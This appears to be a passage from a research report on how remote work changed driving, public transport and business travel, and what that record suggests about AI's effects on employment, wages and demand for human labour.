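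Zheng argues that the effect does not just reflect the emergency, because it was about as large in late 2022 as in early 2020. If closures and fear had caused most of it, it should have shrunk as they faded. The effect was only about a quarter as large in New York State as in Texas, probably because many New Yorkers take the train to work, so staying at home often removes no car journey.

But the effect on driving is too large for commuting alone to explain. In the federal forecast of 1993, as Niles restated it, commuting made up about 30% of all driving. If 1% of commuters stay at home, driving should fall by about 0.3%, or less if they run new errands. The other 0.7% has to come from trips other than commutes. Remote workers may have given up lunches out and visits to clients, for example, or the estimate may include some of the effect of closures and caution.

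The team also projected that 10% fewer people on site would reduce public transport use by 2.4 billion trips a year. The University of Florida's *Remote work cuts car travel and emissions, but hurts public transit ridership* (2024) describes the same projection as the effect of a 10% increase in remote workers, which is a much smaller change. If 14% of people work at home, 10% more remote workers means 1.6% fewer people on site.

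### An extra trip on days at home

In *Does telecommuting reduce trip-making?*, Obeid, Anderson and colleagues (2024) followed individuals instead of states, linking phone location data to five rounds of surveys. The surveys had nearly 2,000 participants and ran from August 2020 to July 2021, according to McCahill's *Workers offset their commute travel when working from home*.

Obeid and colleagues measured how each person's travel changed when they worked at home more or less often. This removes the effect of anything about a person that stays the same, such as a taste for driving or a job that involves visiting clients. The English survey could not do this, because it compared remote workers with other people. The method does not remove the effect of things that change along with a person's remote work. For example, someone who has been vaccinated may go back to the office and start eating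 out again in the same month.

People made about one more non-commute trip on a day at home than on a day when they commuted. Each extra day at home also added about one trip to the weekly total, which suggests that these trips were new rather than moved from other days. They were shorter than the commutes they replaced, and total travel fell by about 15 kilometres (nine miles) for each day at home.

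McCahill reports that the saving fell from almost ten miles a day early in the pandemic to only about three once vaccines were widespread, because people began to make more and longer trips on days at home. The later figure is far below the 40 miles a day in the California pilot, but close to the roughly four miles per remote day that full-time remote workers saved in the recent Puget Sound surveys.

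The research organisation Brookings compared all travel in autumn 2019 and autumn 2022, using data from Replica, a company that simulates a whole population's trips from phone locations and public records. *With commuting down, cities must rethink their transportation networks* reports that people in all 109 metropolitan areas studied replaced long commutes with shorter, more frequent trips to eat, shop and run errands. Brookings' note on the method (2023) gives national averages, for all means of travel, of 31,401 miles per household per year in 2019 and 31,564 in 2022, a rise of 0.5%.

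The averages are per household, so growth in the number of households cannot have hidden a fall in travel. But a comparison of two autumns has no control group. Polzin, Batur and Pendyala (2024) note that social and recreational travel came back strongly after the pandemic. If everyone had gone back to the office, some of that travel would probably still have returned, and households would then have travelled further in 2022 than they did.

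The averages also hide large local differences. Streetsblog USA's *Study* reports that travel rose by 15.2% around Sarasota in Florida and fell by 12.7% around Madison in Wisconsin. Brookings could not explain the gap by population growth, economic activity or the number of jobs suited to remote work. Its best guess was that people in some places could walk to nearby shops, while people in others drove a long way for each errand. Adie Tomer of Brookings suggests that people have a "travel budget" and used the time they no longer spent commuting for errands. If that budget were fixed, total travel time would not fall anywhere, so the idea fits the national average much better than it fits Madison.

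By contrast, *Post-COVID Travel Patterns* (Moeinaddini, 2026), a review for California's transport department, reports that the 2022 federal household travel survey found a drop in shopping and personal errands. The survey also found that people made fewer trips per day than before, but longer ones. Replica's figures depend on a model, and people forget trips when they fill in surveys, so neither source settles whether errands rose or fell. Obeid and colleagues' finding is more specific, because they compared the same people's days at home and at work.

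### How driving recovered

By 2022, Americans were driving 99.3% as much as before the pandemic, according to Speroni and Taylor. GAO found that 2024 was the first year in which driving exceeded its 2019 total of 3.26 trillion miles. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Volume Trends*, driving reached 3.32 trillion miles in 2025, 0.9% more than in 2024 and 1.9% more than in 2019. The agency reports that driving in the first half of 2026 was another 0.8% higher than a year earlier.

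In that half-year, traffic fell from a year earlier only in May. CollisionWeek's *U.S. Traffic Volume Down in May Compared to 2025* (2026) reports that this was the first such fall since February 2025, in a month when petrol prices were the highest since July 2022 because of the war with Iran. Growth resumed in June.

This recovery is compatible with the estimate by Zheng and colleagues. They estimated how much less people drove than they would have if more of them had worked on site, whereas the federal totals compare one year with another. Remote work can reduce driving by several per cent while the total returns to its old level, if driving would otherwise have grown by about as much.

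According to the Census Bureau, the share of workers who work mainly at home rose from 5.7% in 2019 to 12.9% in 2025, so the share working on site fell by 7.6%, from 94.3% to 87.1%. For Obeid and colleagues' results, we assume 160 million workers with 240 working days a year. If the share of days worked at home rose from 5% to 27%, people worked about 8.4 billion more days at home in 2025 than they would have at the old rate.

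| Estimate | Driving removed in 2025 | Growth in driving from 2019 to 2025 without the extra remote work |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues: 1% less driving for every 1% fewer people on site | 7.6% | 10% |
| Obeid and colleagues, average: 9 miles saved per day at home | 2.3% | 4% |
| Obeid and colleagues, after vaccines: 3 miles saved per day at home | 0.8% | 3% |

Obeid and colleagues measured all travel, so the last two rows probably overstate the effect on driving. These rows also leave out other drivers who took the freed-up road space.

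All three rows are compatible with a full recovery, but they are not equally plausible. Zheng and colleagues' estimate implies that driving would have grown by 1.6% a year without the extra remote work, nearly twice as fast as it grew in 2025. If it would instead have grown by 0.9% a year, or 5.5% from 2019 to 2025, remote work would have removed about 3.4% of driving by 2025, less than half of what their estimate implies.

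The one-for-one estimate is harder to believe when we count days instead of people. The share of days worked on site fell from about 95% to 73%, a relative drop of 23%. If driving had fallen in proportion, then without remote work Americans would now be driving about a third more than in 2019. The one-for-one effect may hold for people who stop going to a workplace altogether, but it can't hold for every day worked at home. A net reduction in driving of 1% to 4% fits the evidence best. This is larger than most estimates from before the pandemic, as we would expect when far more people work at home, but a few years of ordinary growth in driving are enough to cancel it.

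### Does remote work now add driving?

*Digital lifestyles and mobility dynamics* (Ke, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares home working and driving across California's counties, using data from Replica. In 2019, counties with more home working had less driving per resident. From 2021 to 2023, each extra percentage point of home working was associated with about 0.3% more driving. The researchers think remote work replaced trips while it was rare, but began to add them once people had reorganised their lives around it.

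This agrees with Speroni and Taylor, who reviewed nearly 100 publications and concluded that telecommuting is more likely to increase remote workers' driving than to reduce it. But Ke and colleagues' evidence for a reversal is weak, for three reasons:

- They had only one home-working figure per county per year, from a typical autumn Thursday, and applied it to all 12 months. The 2,088 monthly observations for 2021 to 2023 therefore contain only 174 separate figures for home working.
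- Their method compares each county with itself over time, which requires home working to change within the county. In 2019 their figures for it did not change at all. Taken literally, their result for that year means that one more percentage point of home working cuts driving by 20 miles per person, when the average is only 27.
- To separate cause from effect after 2020, they predicted each county's home working from its industries in 2019 and the national rise of telework in those industries. A county full of software firms should have seen a larger rise than a farming county. In their results, however, a higher prediction goes with less home working, so the prediction does not work as they intended.

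Remote work may still increase driving over time. Planners in one area told GAO that new residents were arriving in large numbers from a bigger city nearby, because people accept a longer commute if they only make it once or twice a week. According to Moeinaddini, researchers still know little about how such moves affect driving.

### Emptier rush hours

Total driving recovered, but its purposes and timing changed. GAO surveyed the regional bodies that plan American transport, and 49% of those in large areas said people made fewer commutes in 2024 than in 2019, while 62% reported more trips for other purposes. Some of those trips, such as the drive to a child's school, used to be part of the commute. In large areas, 3.7% fewer people drove to work in the morning rush hours than in 2019, and more set off in the late morning.

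A few missing drivers can make a crowded road much faster. Moeinaddini reports that by 2025 driving in Southern California had returned to 97% of its earlier level, but the hours lost to delay were at only 71%. Five years after the offices emptied, the triple convergence that Downs expected had not completely refilled the peak. Many workers can now choose whether and when to travel, so fewer of them may want to drive at eight in the morning. Remote work has made the journey easier for people who still have to commute, even though it has hardly changed the number of miles driven in the region.

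### Public transport lost more than driving

Public transport did not recover in the same way. GAO compared passenger trips and fares in the 2019 and 2024 fiscal years:

| Size of urban area | Passenger trips | Fare revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Large (1 million people or more) | −22.7% | −31.7% |
| Medium (200,000 to 1 million) | −20.7% | −5.7% |
| Small (50,000 to 200,000) | −21.0% | −9.3% |

Of the 26 American cities with the most public transport, only one had more passengers in 2024 than in 2019. Large urban areas lost about 2 billion trips a year.

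Zheng explains that people use public transport mostly to get to work, but use cars for many other trips, which continue when they work at home. This accounts for only part of the difference. Even if every passenger were a commuter, a 1% fall in the number of people working on site would reduce trips by only 1%, unless those who stayed at home had used public transport more than other workers. Many of them had, because trains and buses serve the city-centre offices where remote work is most common. APTA (2026), the public transport industry's association, says that ridership fell most in cities built around technology firms and corporate offices.

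In large areas, the loss of trips almost exactly matches Zheng and colleagues' estimate. The share of people working mainly at home there rose from 6.2% to 15.0%, so about 9.4% fewer people worked on site. Multiplying that by 2.3 gives a predicted loss of 22% of trips. However, small areas lost nearly as large a share of their passengers, although telework grew much less there. Only 15% of planners in small areas with falling ridership blamed telework, compared with 70% in large areas. Something other than telework must have driven away about a fifth of passengers in small areas, and it may have affected large areas too. GAO's interviewees mentioned driver shortages and passengers' fears for their safety.

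Losing commuters also affects roads and public transport differently. Other drivers tend to take the road space that a telecommuter frees, but when a train passenger stays at home, the operator loses a fare. If it then runs fewer trains, the service gets worse for the remaining passengers, and some of them leave too. In GAO's survey, 68% of planners in large areas said operators had cut services. Fairfield in California dropped three of its eight bus routes in 2022, partly because of falling ridership and a budget shortfall.

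Operators can sometimes reverse the decline. Cincinnati added evening, weekend and cross-town buses, and by 2024 had more bus passengers than in 2019. Richmond, Virginia, abolished fares in 2020 and passed its 2019 ridership in 2023. Both changes also help people who are not commuting to an office. However, two other operators that GAO interviewed had cut or simplified their fares but had not regained all their passengers.

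### Business trips

In November 2020, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates predicted, without giving a date, that over 50% of business travel and over 30% of days in the office would disappear (Frary, 2020). He reasoned that flying to see someone would no longer be the "gold standard", so a trip would have to pass a "very high threshold" (Skift, 2020). Two months later, Oxford Economics' *In a post-pandemic world, what happens to business travel?* (2021) disagreed.

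The forecast for offices was fairly close in the United States. The share of workdays spent on site fell from about 95% before the pandemic to 69% in 2022, then rose to 73% in 2026. Those shares are 27% and 23% below the pre-pandemic level.

The forecast for business travel was much less accurate. The main figures come from the Global Business Travel Association, a trade body, whose 2026 report covers 72 countries.

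| Measure | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, before inflation | $1.59 trillion in 2025, with a record $1.71 trillion forecast for 2026 | WICPA |
| Spending, after inflation | 14% below its pre-pandemic level, on the forecast for 2025 | Northstar Meetings Group |
| Number of trips | 1.82 billion in 2025, with 1.84 billion forecast for 2026 | Serviced Apartment News |

Global business travel spending is expected to reach a record $1.7 trillion in 2026 (WICPA, *Global business travel spending expected to hit record $1.7T in 2026*, 2026), but most of the latest growth comes from higher prices. The Global Business Travel Association (GBTA) expects spending to rise by 7.2% in 2026, while the trip numbers in Serviced Apartment News' *Global business travel spending to hit $1.71 trillion in 2026* imply only about 1% more trips. Visa, the payment company, sponsored the GBTA report,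 which was the association's first to analyse the number of trips, according to Chipkin's *GBTA Report Forecasts $1.71 Trillion in Business Travel Spending This Year* (2026).

Inflation-adjusted spending is therefore a better test of Gates's forecast than the record in dollars. The 14% figure in Northstar Meetings Group's *GBTA Projects Slower Business Travel Growth in 2025-'26* comes from GBTA's 2025 report, which expected spending to grow by 6.6% that year. Spending grew by 8.4%, so the gap may have been slightly smaller. A trade body has reasons to present its industry as healthy, which makes its finding of a lasting loss more credible.

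The number of trips may have fallen by more than 14% if travel prices rose faster than other prices. If the average trip costs 10% more than before the pandemic after inflation, the number of trips has fallen by 22%. For the number to have halved, the average trip would have to cost 72% more after inflation. Hotel rates for group bookings at the end of 2025 were 39% above their 2019 level before adjusting for inflation, according to Travel Tomorrow's *Business travel market value predicted to smash $2.1 trillion*. The number of trips therefore almost certainly fell by much less than half.

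As with driving, comparing with 2019 can hide some substitution, because business travel might otherwise have grown. Spending is now about 24% below where it would have been if it had risen by 2% a year after inflation from 2019 to 2025. Some of that gap may be due to higher fares and tighter company budgets rather than video calls.

Hotel bookings offer a clue about which trips companies gave up. Travel Tomorrow reports that nights in group bookings, which people make for conferences and other events, had returned to 97% of their 2019 level. If events have almost recovered while business travel as a whole has not, companies have probably cut smaller trips more heavily, such as visits to a colleague in another office. A video call can serve most of the purpose of such a visit, but a conference also lets attendees meet people they had not planned to see.

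## What the travel record predicts for human labour, and where the comparison fails

To forecast travel, researchers had to estimate how many trips telecommunications would replace and how many they would add. Forecasters of human work likewise have to estimate how many hours of work AI will take over and how much extra work people will want done once it is cheaper.

Few writers have directly compared telecommunications' effect on travel with AI's effect on work. The transport newsletter *Technology could replace us. Doesn't mean it will* does so briefly, arguing that AI may not replace everyone it could, since most people still go out every day even though they can now work, shop and socialise from the sofa. *Are Software Automation and Teleworkers Substitutes?* uses surveys of about 10,000 Japanese workers to examine a different question, whether firms that invest in telework also invest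 in automation. Its preliminary finding is that they do. This report builds its fuller comparison from travel research and the economics of automation.

### A model with one product

Suppose an accounting firm prepares tax returns using only human labour. Then AI takes over a fraction *s* of the hours, the automated share. Each human hour that AI replaces costs the firm *c* instead of the wage *w*. We assume the wage stays fixed and competition keeps the price of a return equal to the cost of preparing it.

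The human hours in each return fall to (1 − *s*) of their old level. The price falls to 1 − *s*(1 − *c*/*w*) of its old level, because the firm saves the difference between *w* and *c* on every hour it hands over. The number of returns that clients buy then depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. Multiplying hours per return by the number of returns gives the total:

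Human hours compared with before = (1 − *s*) × [1 − *s*(1 − *c*/*w*)]^(−*e*)

For example, a tax return that takes ten hours at $50 an hour costs $500. If AI takes over half the hours at a tenth of the hourly cost, the human part costs $250 and the AI part $25, so the price falls to $275. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, clients buy 1.82 times as many returns. Each needs half as much human work, so total human hours fall by about 9%.

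The table gives the results for other values, with AI still costing a tenth of the wage. A figure above 1 means people work more hours than before.

| Automated share | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 1.5 | Elasticity needed to keep human hours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.71 | 1.35 | 1.26 |
| 95% | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 1.55 |
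| 99% | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 2.08 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | None is high enough |

With an elasticity of 1 or less, human hours fall from the start. With an elasticity of 1.5, they rise until AI does about 78% of the work, are back at their starting level at about 94%, and then drop steeply. Because AI still costs something, the price can never fall below a tenth of its old level. At this elasticity, clients therefore never buy more than about 32 times as many returns, while human hours per return can fall to zero.

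The blog Continuations makes a similar point without a demand curve. If AI cuts the labour needed to make a product by 90%, people have to buy ten times as much to keep the same number of workers busy, and for many products they clearly won't. Farm employment fell because people could not eat much more as food became cheaper.

The model leaves out several important effects. A monopolist may keep the savings as profit instead of cutting the price, in which case demand doesn't grow. Workers who lose their jobs also have less to spend. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that automates keeps the whole cost saving, while most of the lost spending hits its rivals, so firms automate more than is good for them as a group. On the other hand, customers who pay less for tax returns have money left for other things, which may take human labour to produce. Albrecht (2026) relies mainly on this effect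 to answer fears of mass unemployment in *You are not a horse*, asking where each "saved dollar" goes next.

Demand elasticity is also central in more elaborate models, but the threshold differs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can hire people or AI workers. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, but by only 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4. AI did about a third of the work in both cases. Under the one-product formula, human hours would have grown at an elasticity of 1.5 with that share of work automated. The formula therefore shows which quantities matter, but not the exact elasticity at which jobs are safe.

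### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, divide production into tasks that either people or machines can do. When machines take over a task, this has a displacement effect, the (1 − *s*) in the formula. It also has a productivity effect, the part in square brackets, because cheaper production leads people to buy more. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that automation always reduces labour's share of the value produced, but may raise or lower the demand for labour.

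In the tax example, spending on returns can rise while the wage bill falls. At an automated share of 95% and an elasticity of 1.5, clients spend 2.6 times as much on returns as before. But only 34% of that money pays for human work, so the total wage bill is 9% lower.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also argue that "brilliant" automation threatens workers less than mediocre automation that is only slightly cheaper than they are. The formula agrees. If AI does half of the hours and the elasticity is 1.5, human hours rise by 23% when AI costs a tenth of the wage. They fall by 23% when it costs half the wage, because the price falls too little to attract enough new clients. An automated telephone line that replaces a clerk but saves the company very little is therefore bad for employment.

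The formula omits their other effect, which is to create new tasks. According to *Automation and New Tasks*, technology automated old tasks but also created new ones that people did better than machines, without which workers would have been left with a shrinking set of old jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of American employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth. New tasks resemble the trips that telecommunications cause, because nobody could have counted either in advance.

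### Bottleneck tasks

The formula also treats all hours as alike, but some tasks limit how much the others can produce. A task is a bottleneck if people still do it and the product can't be finished without it. The Australian Treasury lecture *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (2026) explains that even an unlimited supply of an easy task can't raise output beyond what the hardest task allows.

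In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model products in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. Suppose a report is worth $1,000 if both its analysis and its presentation are perfect. If each reaches 80%, the report is worth $640, and one more percentage point of quality in the analysis adds $8. If AI then makes the presentation perfect, the same improvement adds $10, and the analyst has more time to make it. Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can therefore raise workers' income, and that indices that add up the automatable tasks in a job overstate how many workers AI will displace.

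Jobs with many tasks are also harder to automate completely. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) assumes that each job has τ essential tasks, drawn independently. If AI can do a fraction β of all tasks, the chance that it can do the whole job is β^τ. An AI that can do 90% of tasks can therefore do 90% of jobs with one essential task, but only 35% of jobs with ten. The tasks in a real job are not independent, however. An AI system that can do nine of a bookkeeper's tasks can probably do the tenth, so the chance that AI can do all ten is higher than 35%.

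### The Jevons argument

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons predicted that efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal, because people would find more uses for steam power. Coal use did grow, a case of backfire. Similarly, people drive further when their cars use less fuel (Michigan Public, 2025).

Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, applies the argument about coal to labour. Slok expects cheaper legal, accounting and consulting services to increase demand so much that these fields employ more people. For example, if one programmer can do the work of five, many small organisations that never commissioned software may start to.

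According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), this works only if demand responds strongly to price and AI is a poor substitute for the people involved. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily producers switch between AI and labour when their relative price changes. In the paper's example, the two begin as equally important and AI then doubles in efficiency. If workers earn what they add to output and their number stays the same, the paper's formula gives these results:

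| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Pay per worker | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitute) | +33% | +78% | Rises from 50% to 67% |
| 5 (close substitute) | +48% | +8% | Falls from 50% to 36% |

The economy grows more when AI is a close substitute, but workers gain much less.

One weakness in Slok's comparison with coal is that a better steam engine still burned coal, so more engine power meant more coal, while AI can reduce the human work in a service to nothing. The blog Continuations also points out that Jevons was wrong about coal in the long run. Coal use grew with efficiency until oil and natural gas could replace it, which he did not foresee.

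### Four predictions

If AI affects work as telecommunications affected travel, we should expect four things.

**Studies of single tasks overstate replacement.** Narrow travel studies found more substitution than the broader ones Mokhtarian reviewed, and the same should be true of AI studies. Suppose AI halves the time a task takes in an experiment, and that task fills a fifth of the working week. The automated share of the whole job is then 10%. If the elasticity is 1 and AI costs a tenth of the wage, employment falls by about 1%, even though the experiment correctly measured a 50% saving on the task.

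**Totals change less than their parts.** Total driving recovered after the pandemic, although far more people worked at home. If an occupation with 5% of all jobs shrinks by 20% because of AI, and none of the displaced workers find other work, total employment falls by 1%. The travel record predicts a smaller fall, because the money saved is spent on other things and displaced workers move to other jobs.

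**Work that a technology can closely replace declines most.** The telegraph put the Pony Express out of business but had little effect on most other travel. Jobs followed the same pattern when the internet spread. Sigelman's *How the internet rewired work* reports that telemarketing jobs fell by 75%, and that counter-clerk jobs fell by 30% between 2015 and 2023. Travel agents, whose core task was booking, also lost work. Plumbers and finance managers, whose jobs combine judgement, coordination and hands-on work, mostly kept theirs. With AI, the largest losses should be in jobs that consist almost entirely of tasks it can finish without help.

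**Adoption lags behind capability.** Most Americans who could have telecommuted in 1992 did not. Factories were also slow to switch to electric power. According to Noahpinion's *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?*, Thomas Edison built generating stations in 1881, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners gained little until they rearranged their buildings around small motors. In the formula, *s* is the share of work that firms have actually handed over, which may be far below the share AI could do.

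Each prediction could turn out to be wrong:

| Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Studies of single tasks overstate replacement | Employment in an occupation falls by as much as the hours that task studies say AI saves |
| Totals respond less than their parts | Other jobs fail to grow, and total employment falls by the full number of jobs lost in exposed occupations |
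| Close substitutes lose most | Losses are just as large in jobs where AI can do only a few tasks |
| Adoption lags capability | Firms hand over most of the work that AI can do within a year or two of its being able to |

### Who does the extra work?

The largest difference between travel and work is that AI can do some of the work it creates, whereas telecommunications could not make the trips it caused. When a telephone call leads to a visit, someone has to travel, and when an online order leads to a delivery, a van has to drive to the house. But if an AI agent finds faults in old software, the firm can pay an engineer to repair them or give the repairs to another agent.

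Suppose that telecommunications replace some of 100 existing trips and cause 60 new ones. Now suppose that AI takes over part of a job that used to need 100 hours, that lower prices increase the total work to 160 hours, and that AI does the same share of the new work as of the old.

| Share replaced | Trips that people make | Hours that people work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 + 60 = 110 | 50% of 160 = 80 |
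| 90% | 10 + 60 = 70 | 10% of 160 = 16 |
| 100% | 0 + 60 = 60 | 0% of 160 = 0 |

At 50%, travel has grown and human work has shrunk, although the share replaced and the amount of new activity are the same in both cases. The results differ because all the new trips are added to the travel that remains, while AI does the same share of the new work as of the old.

The table exaggerates the contrast somewhat. People can handle many new contacts remotely too, and a firm that finds a customer abroad may never visit. As video links improve, each new contact may lead to fewer trips. But some purposes, such as cutting hair or delivering a sofa, will always need a journey. Office work has no equally clear limit, since much of it is reading, writing, calculating and talking, which AI systems already do.

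Earlier machines were more like telecommunications in this respect. Power looms reduced the labour in each yard of cloth, but cloth became so cheap that textile employment rose for decades, as Albrecht recounts, drawing on the economist James Bessen's work. A loom could not repair itself, sell the cloth or keep a larger mill's accounts, so the mill hired people to do these things. Textile employment eventually fell because people had enough cloth. AI could end such a boom much sooner, while demand is still growing, by taking over the jobs it creates.

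When a technology creates more work, the effect on human labour depends on who can do that work. The computer scientist Cal Newport describes how e-mail and chat programs made messages so easy to send that the average office worker is now interrupted once every two minutes. People had to read and answer those messages, so e-mail and chat took up more of the working day even though they saved time on each message. AI agents may create just as many messages, but other agents can answer them.

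In *A World Without Work*, the economist Daniel Susskind (2026) accepts that past generations worried too much about technological unemployment, because they underestimated how often machines raise the demand for human work at other tasks. But he argues that technological progress may now weaken this effect, a possibility he thinks people who dismiss the danger often miss. His example, quoted by HRM Online, is satellite navigation, which makes human drivers better today but will make driverless cars more efficient tomorrow. Economists call the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to share out the "lump of labour fallacy". Susskind agrees that the amount grows, but calls it a further mistake to assume that people will be best placed to do the new work.

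So far, people do much of the new work that agents create. At Anthropic, for example, employees have moved into building tools to monitor agents. But building these tools is mostly programming, which agents are good at. A new task therefore protects jobs only while people do it better or more cheaply than AI, and that period could be short.

This difference weakens the predictions that studies of single tasks overstate replacement and that totals respond less than their parts. Both depend mainly on people doing the added work. If AI does most of it, a study of a single task may be nearly right about the whole occupation, and workers who lose their jobs may find fewer new ones. The other two predictions, that close substitutes lose most and that adoption lags capability, don't depend on who does the added work.

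### An automated share that keeps rising

Telecommunications improved only slowly as a substitute for travel, whereas AI could become a much closer substitute for labour within a few years.

*Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?* (Narayanan and Pace, 2025) models this change. In the model, customers choose between a human-made and an AI-made version of a product. AI's price falls exponentially, and the elasticity of substitution rises steadily as computing power grows. AI's share of spending is 1 / (1 + *p*^(*f* − 1)), where *p* is AI's price relative to the human price and *f* is the elasticity of substitution.

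| Elasticity of substitution | AI's share of spending at a tenth of the human price | At a hundredth of the human price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 91% | 99% |
| 3 | 99% | 99.99% |

Cheaper AI leaves a larger share of spending for people if it is a poor substitute for their work, because customers need the human version as well, but it drives people out of the market if it is a good substitute. Narayanan and Pace conclude that AI executives who invoke the Jevons paradox, the idea that cheaper AI will lead to far more use of it, are in effect predicting that AI will replace human work. Slok uses the same paradox to predict more human jobs. Both predictions can be right for a while if the whole market grows quickly enough.

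The model is less useful for predicting dates. With Narayanan and Pace's rough starting values, the elasticity would take 20 years to reach 1. But they leave out better hardware and heavier investment, and expect the rate to differ widely between products. If effective computing power grew three times as fast as they assume, the elasticity would reach 1 in about seven years. They also hold the price of human work fixed, although people facing competition from AI might accept less, and they ignore the possibility that AI makes everyone richer.

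A rising automated share also makes early evidence hard to interpret. In the one-product model with an elasticity of 1.5, hours worked in an occupation grow by 35% before they start to fall, and are nearly three-quarters below their original level by the time AI does 99% of the work. When AI does half the work, hours are up 23%, and an observer might conclude that AI complements labour. Growth in an exposed occupation is good evidence of AI's effect on employment at the current automated share, but weak evidence of its effect at a much higher share.

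### More hours and lower pay

More driving means more travel, but more hours of work can leave people worse off if each hour pays less. The one-product model leaves this out because it holds the wage fixed.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses a model in which the wage can change. Automation always raises output per worker in this model, but it raises the wage only if the productivity effect is larger than the displacement effect. If AI is a perfect substitute for labour, the wage falls. In the paper's main case, where AI and labour complement each other, wages rise but a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital.

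Pay also depends on which part of a job AI takes over. Imas's *What will be scarce?* summarises a comparison of two occupations by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. Accounting software removed the simple tasks of bookkeeping clerks. The remaining work required more expertise, so wages rose and fewer people qualified. Inventory systems removed the hard tasks of warehouse workers, so more people could do the job, employment grew and wages fell. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* warns that wages and employment can therefore move in opposite directions. Inventory systems would appear to complement warehouse workers if judged by employment, but to replace them if judged by pay.

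The business writer Sangeet Paul Choudary takes this further in *The Jevons Misunderstanding*. He accepts that AI will often expand demand, but asks who receives the extra money. A company can put AI between workers and their customers, and use the workers' expertise to train the system. The workers then keep their jobs but become easier to replace, and their pay falls while the market grows. This mechanism is plausible, but we would need wage data to tell how common it is. Its effect on pay also depends on workers' bargaining power, which differs greatly between a surgeon and a call centre worker.

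### Comparative advantage

Economists who doubt that AI will end human work often appeal to comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, it makes sense to use AI where its lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. Susskind illustrates this in *What will remain for people to do* with the footballer Lionel Messi. Even if Messi were also the world's fastest knitter, he should leave the knitting to others, because every hour he spent on it would be an hour away from football.

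The argument holds only if AI is scarce. In Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith argues that limits on computing power or energy would keep it scarce, and people would then have well-paid work in a very rich economy. Suppose an hour of computing earns $1,000 in drug research, and AI needs one minute to do bookkeeping that takes a person an hour. Using AI for the bookkeeping costs the firm about $17 in lost research earnings, so it would pay a person up to about $17 an hour to do it.

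That wage could rise or fall. If drug research became ten times as valuable, the firm would pay up to $167 an hour. If new data centres made computing so plentiful that an hour of it earned only $100, the firm would pay less than $2. Comparative advantage ensures that people have something useful to do, but not that they can live on the pay. Susskind makes the same point, and Smith's optimism about wages depends on computing staying valuable as its supply grows.

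Handing work back and forth between people and AI also takes time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a series of steps and shows that comparative advantage can fail to predict who does each step when AI does several in a row. A firm may leave a middle step to AI even if a person is slightly better at it, because briefing the person and checking the result would take more time than the improvement is worth. The paper's later version concludes that the order of tasks matters as well as the share AI can do. A person's remaining task is safer at the start or end of the process than between two automated steps.

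### The demand for human contact

People may also pay for human work because a human does it. The travel record offers some support for this, since many people turned down remote alternatives that worked. Niles argued in *Telecommunications Infrastructure Policy* that as remote contact spreads, meeting face to face becomes a "scarce good" and therefore more valuable. Since the pandemic, conferences seem to have recovered better than other business trips, which fits this argument.

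The economist Alex Imas makes a similar argument about jobs. As AI makes standard goods cheap, people have more to spend, and richer people spend more of their money on services such as teaching, care and hospitality, in which the human is part of the product. Starbucks, for example, automated its cafés, decided this had been a mistake, and hired more baristas. In an experiment Imas ran with colleagues, being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made artwork but only 21% to that of an AI-generated one. Imas estimates that nearly 50 million Americans already work in such sectors.

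The economist Philip Trammell disagrees with Imas. In a reply, he points out that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, yet spend almost nothing on human performers, because inventors kept producing other things to buy. If AI invents new products even faster, those products may draw spending away from human services. Imas answers that performers are a poor guide to human services, which also include nursing and teaching. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of a nurse's or teacher's pay is for human contact, and how much is for treatment or instruction that patients and pupils would accept from a machine.

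Albrecht calculates that if AI took over 85% of the economy and people did 30% of the work in the rest, labour would still receive 4.5% of all income. But if workers receive half of all income today, the economy would have to grow elevenfold for 4.5% of it to equal what they receive now.

The travel evidence supports this argument less than it seems to, because much of the contact that people travel for is unpaid. A visit to an old friend adds a trip to the total but gives nobody a job, so a strong desire for company can keep travel high even if employment falls.

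### Physical and legal limits

Some work requires hands, and robots lag behind software. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proves that if computing power has an upper limit, and automating an essential physical task would take more than that limit, people will always do part of the task. No one knows whether any real task meets that condition. For a task that does, better robotics could reduce the computing needed to below the limit.

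The law also limits automation, because courts and regulators hold people responsible for surgery, aviation and structural engineering. Susskind adds that many people think a human ought to make certain decisions, such as moral ones. Firms also have a reason to keep people involved for now, because AI systems make mistakes. In a 2026 essay quoted by Conversable Economist, Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson point out that a system working alone has to be almost flawless, whereas one that assists an expert can be useful despite its mistakes. That reason weakens as reliability improves, and legislatures can change the rules on who may sign off a design.

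*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives a reason to expect such limits to matter for a long time. In its American data, machines have improved at individual tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people, yet economic growth did not explode, because the slowest tasks held back the rest.

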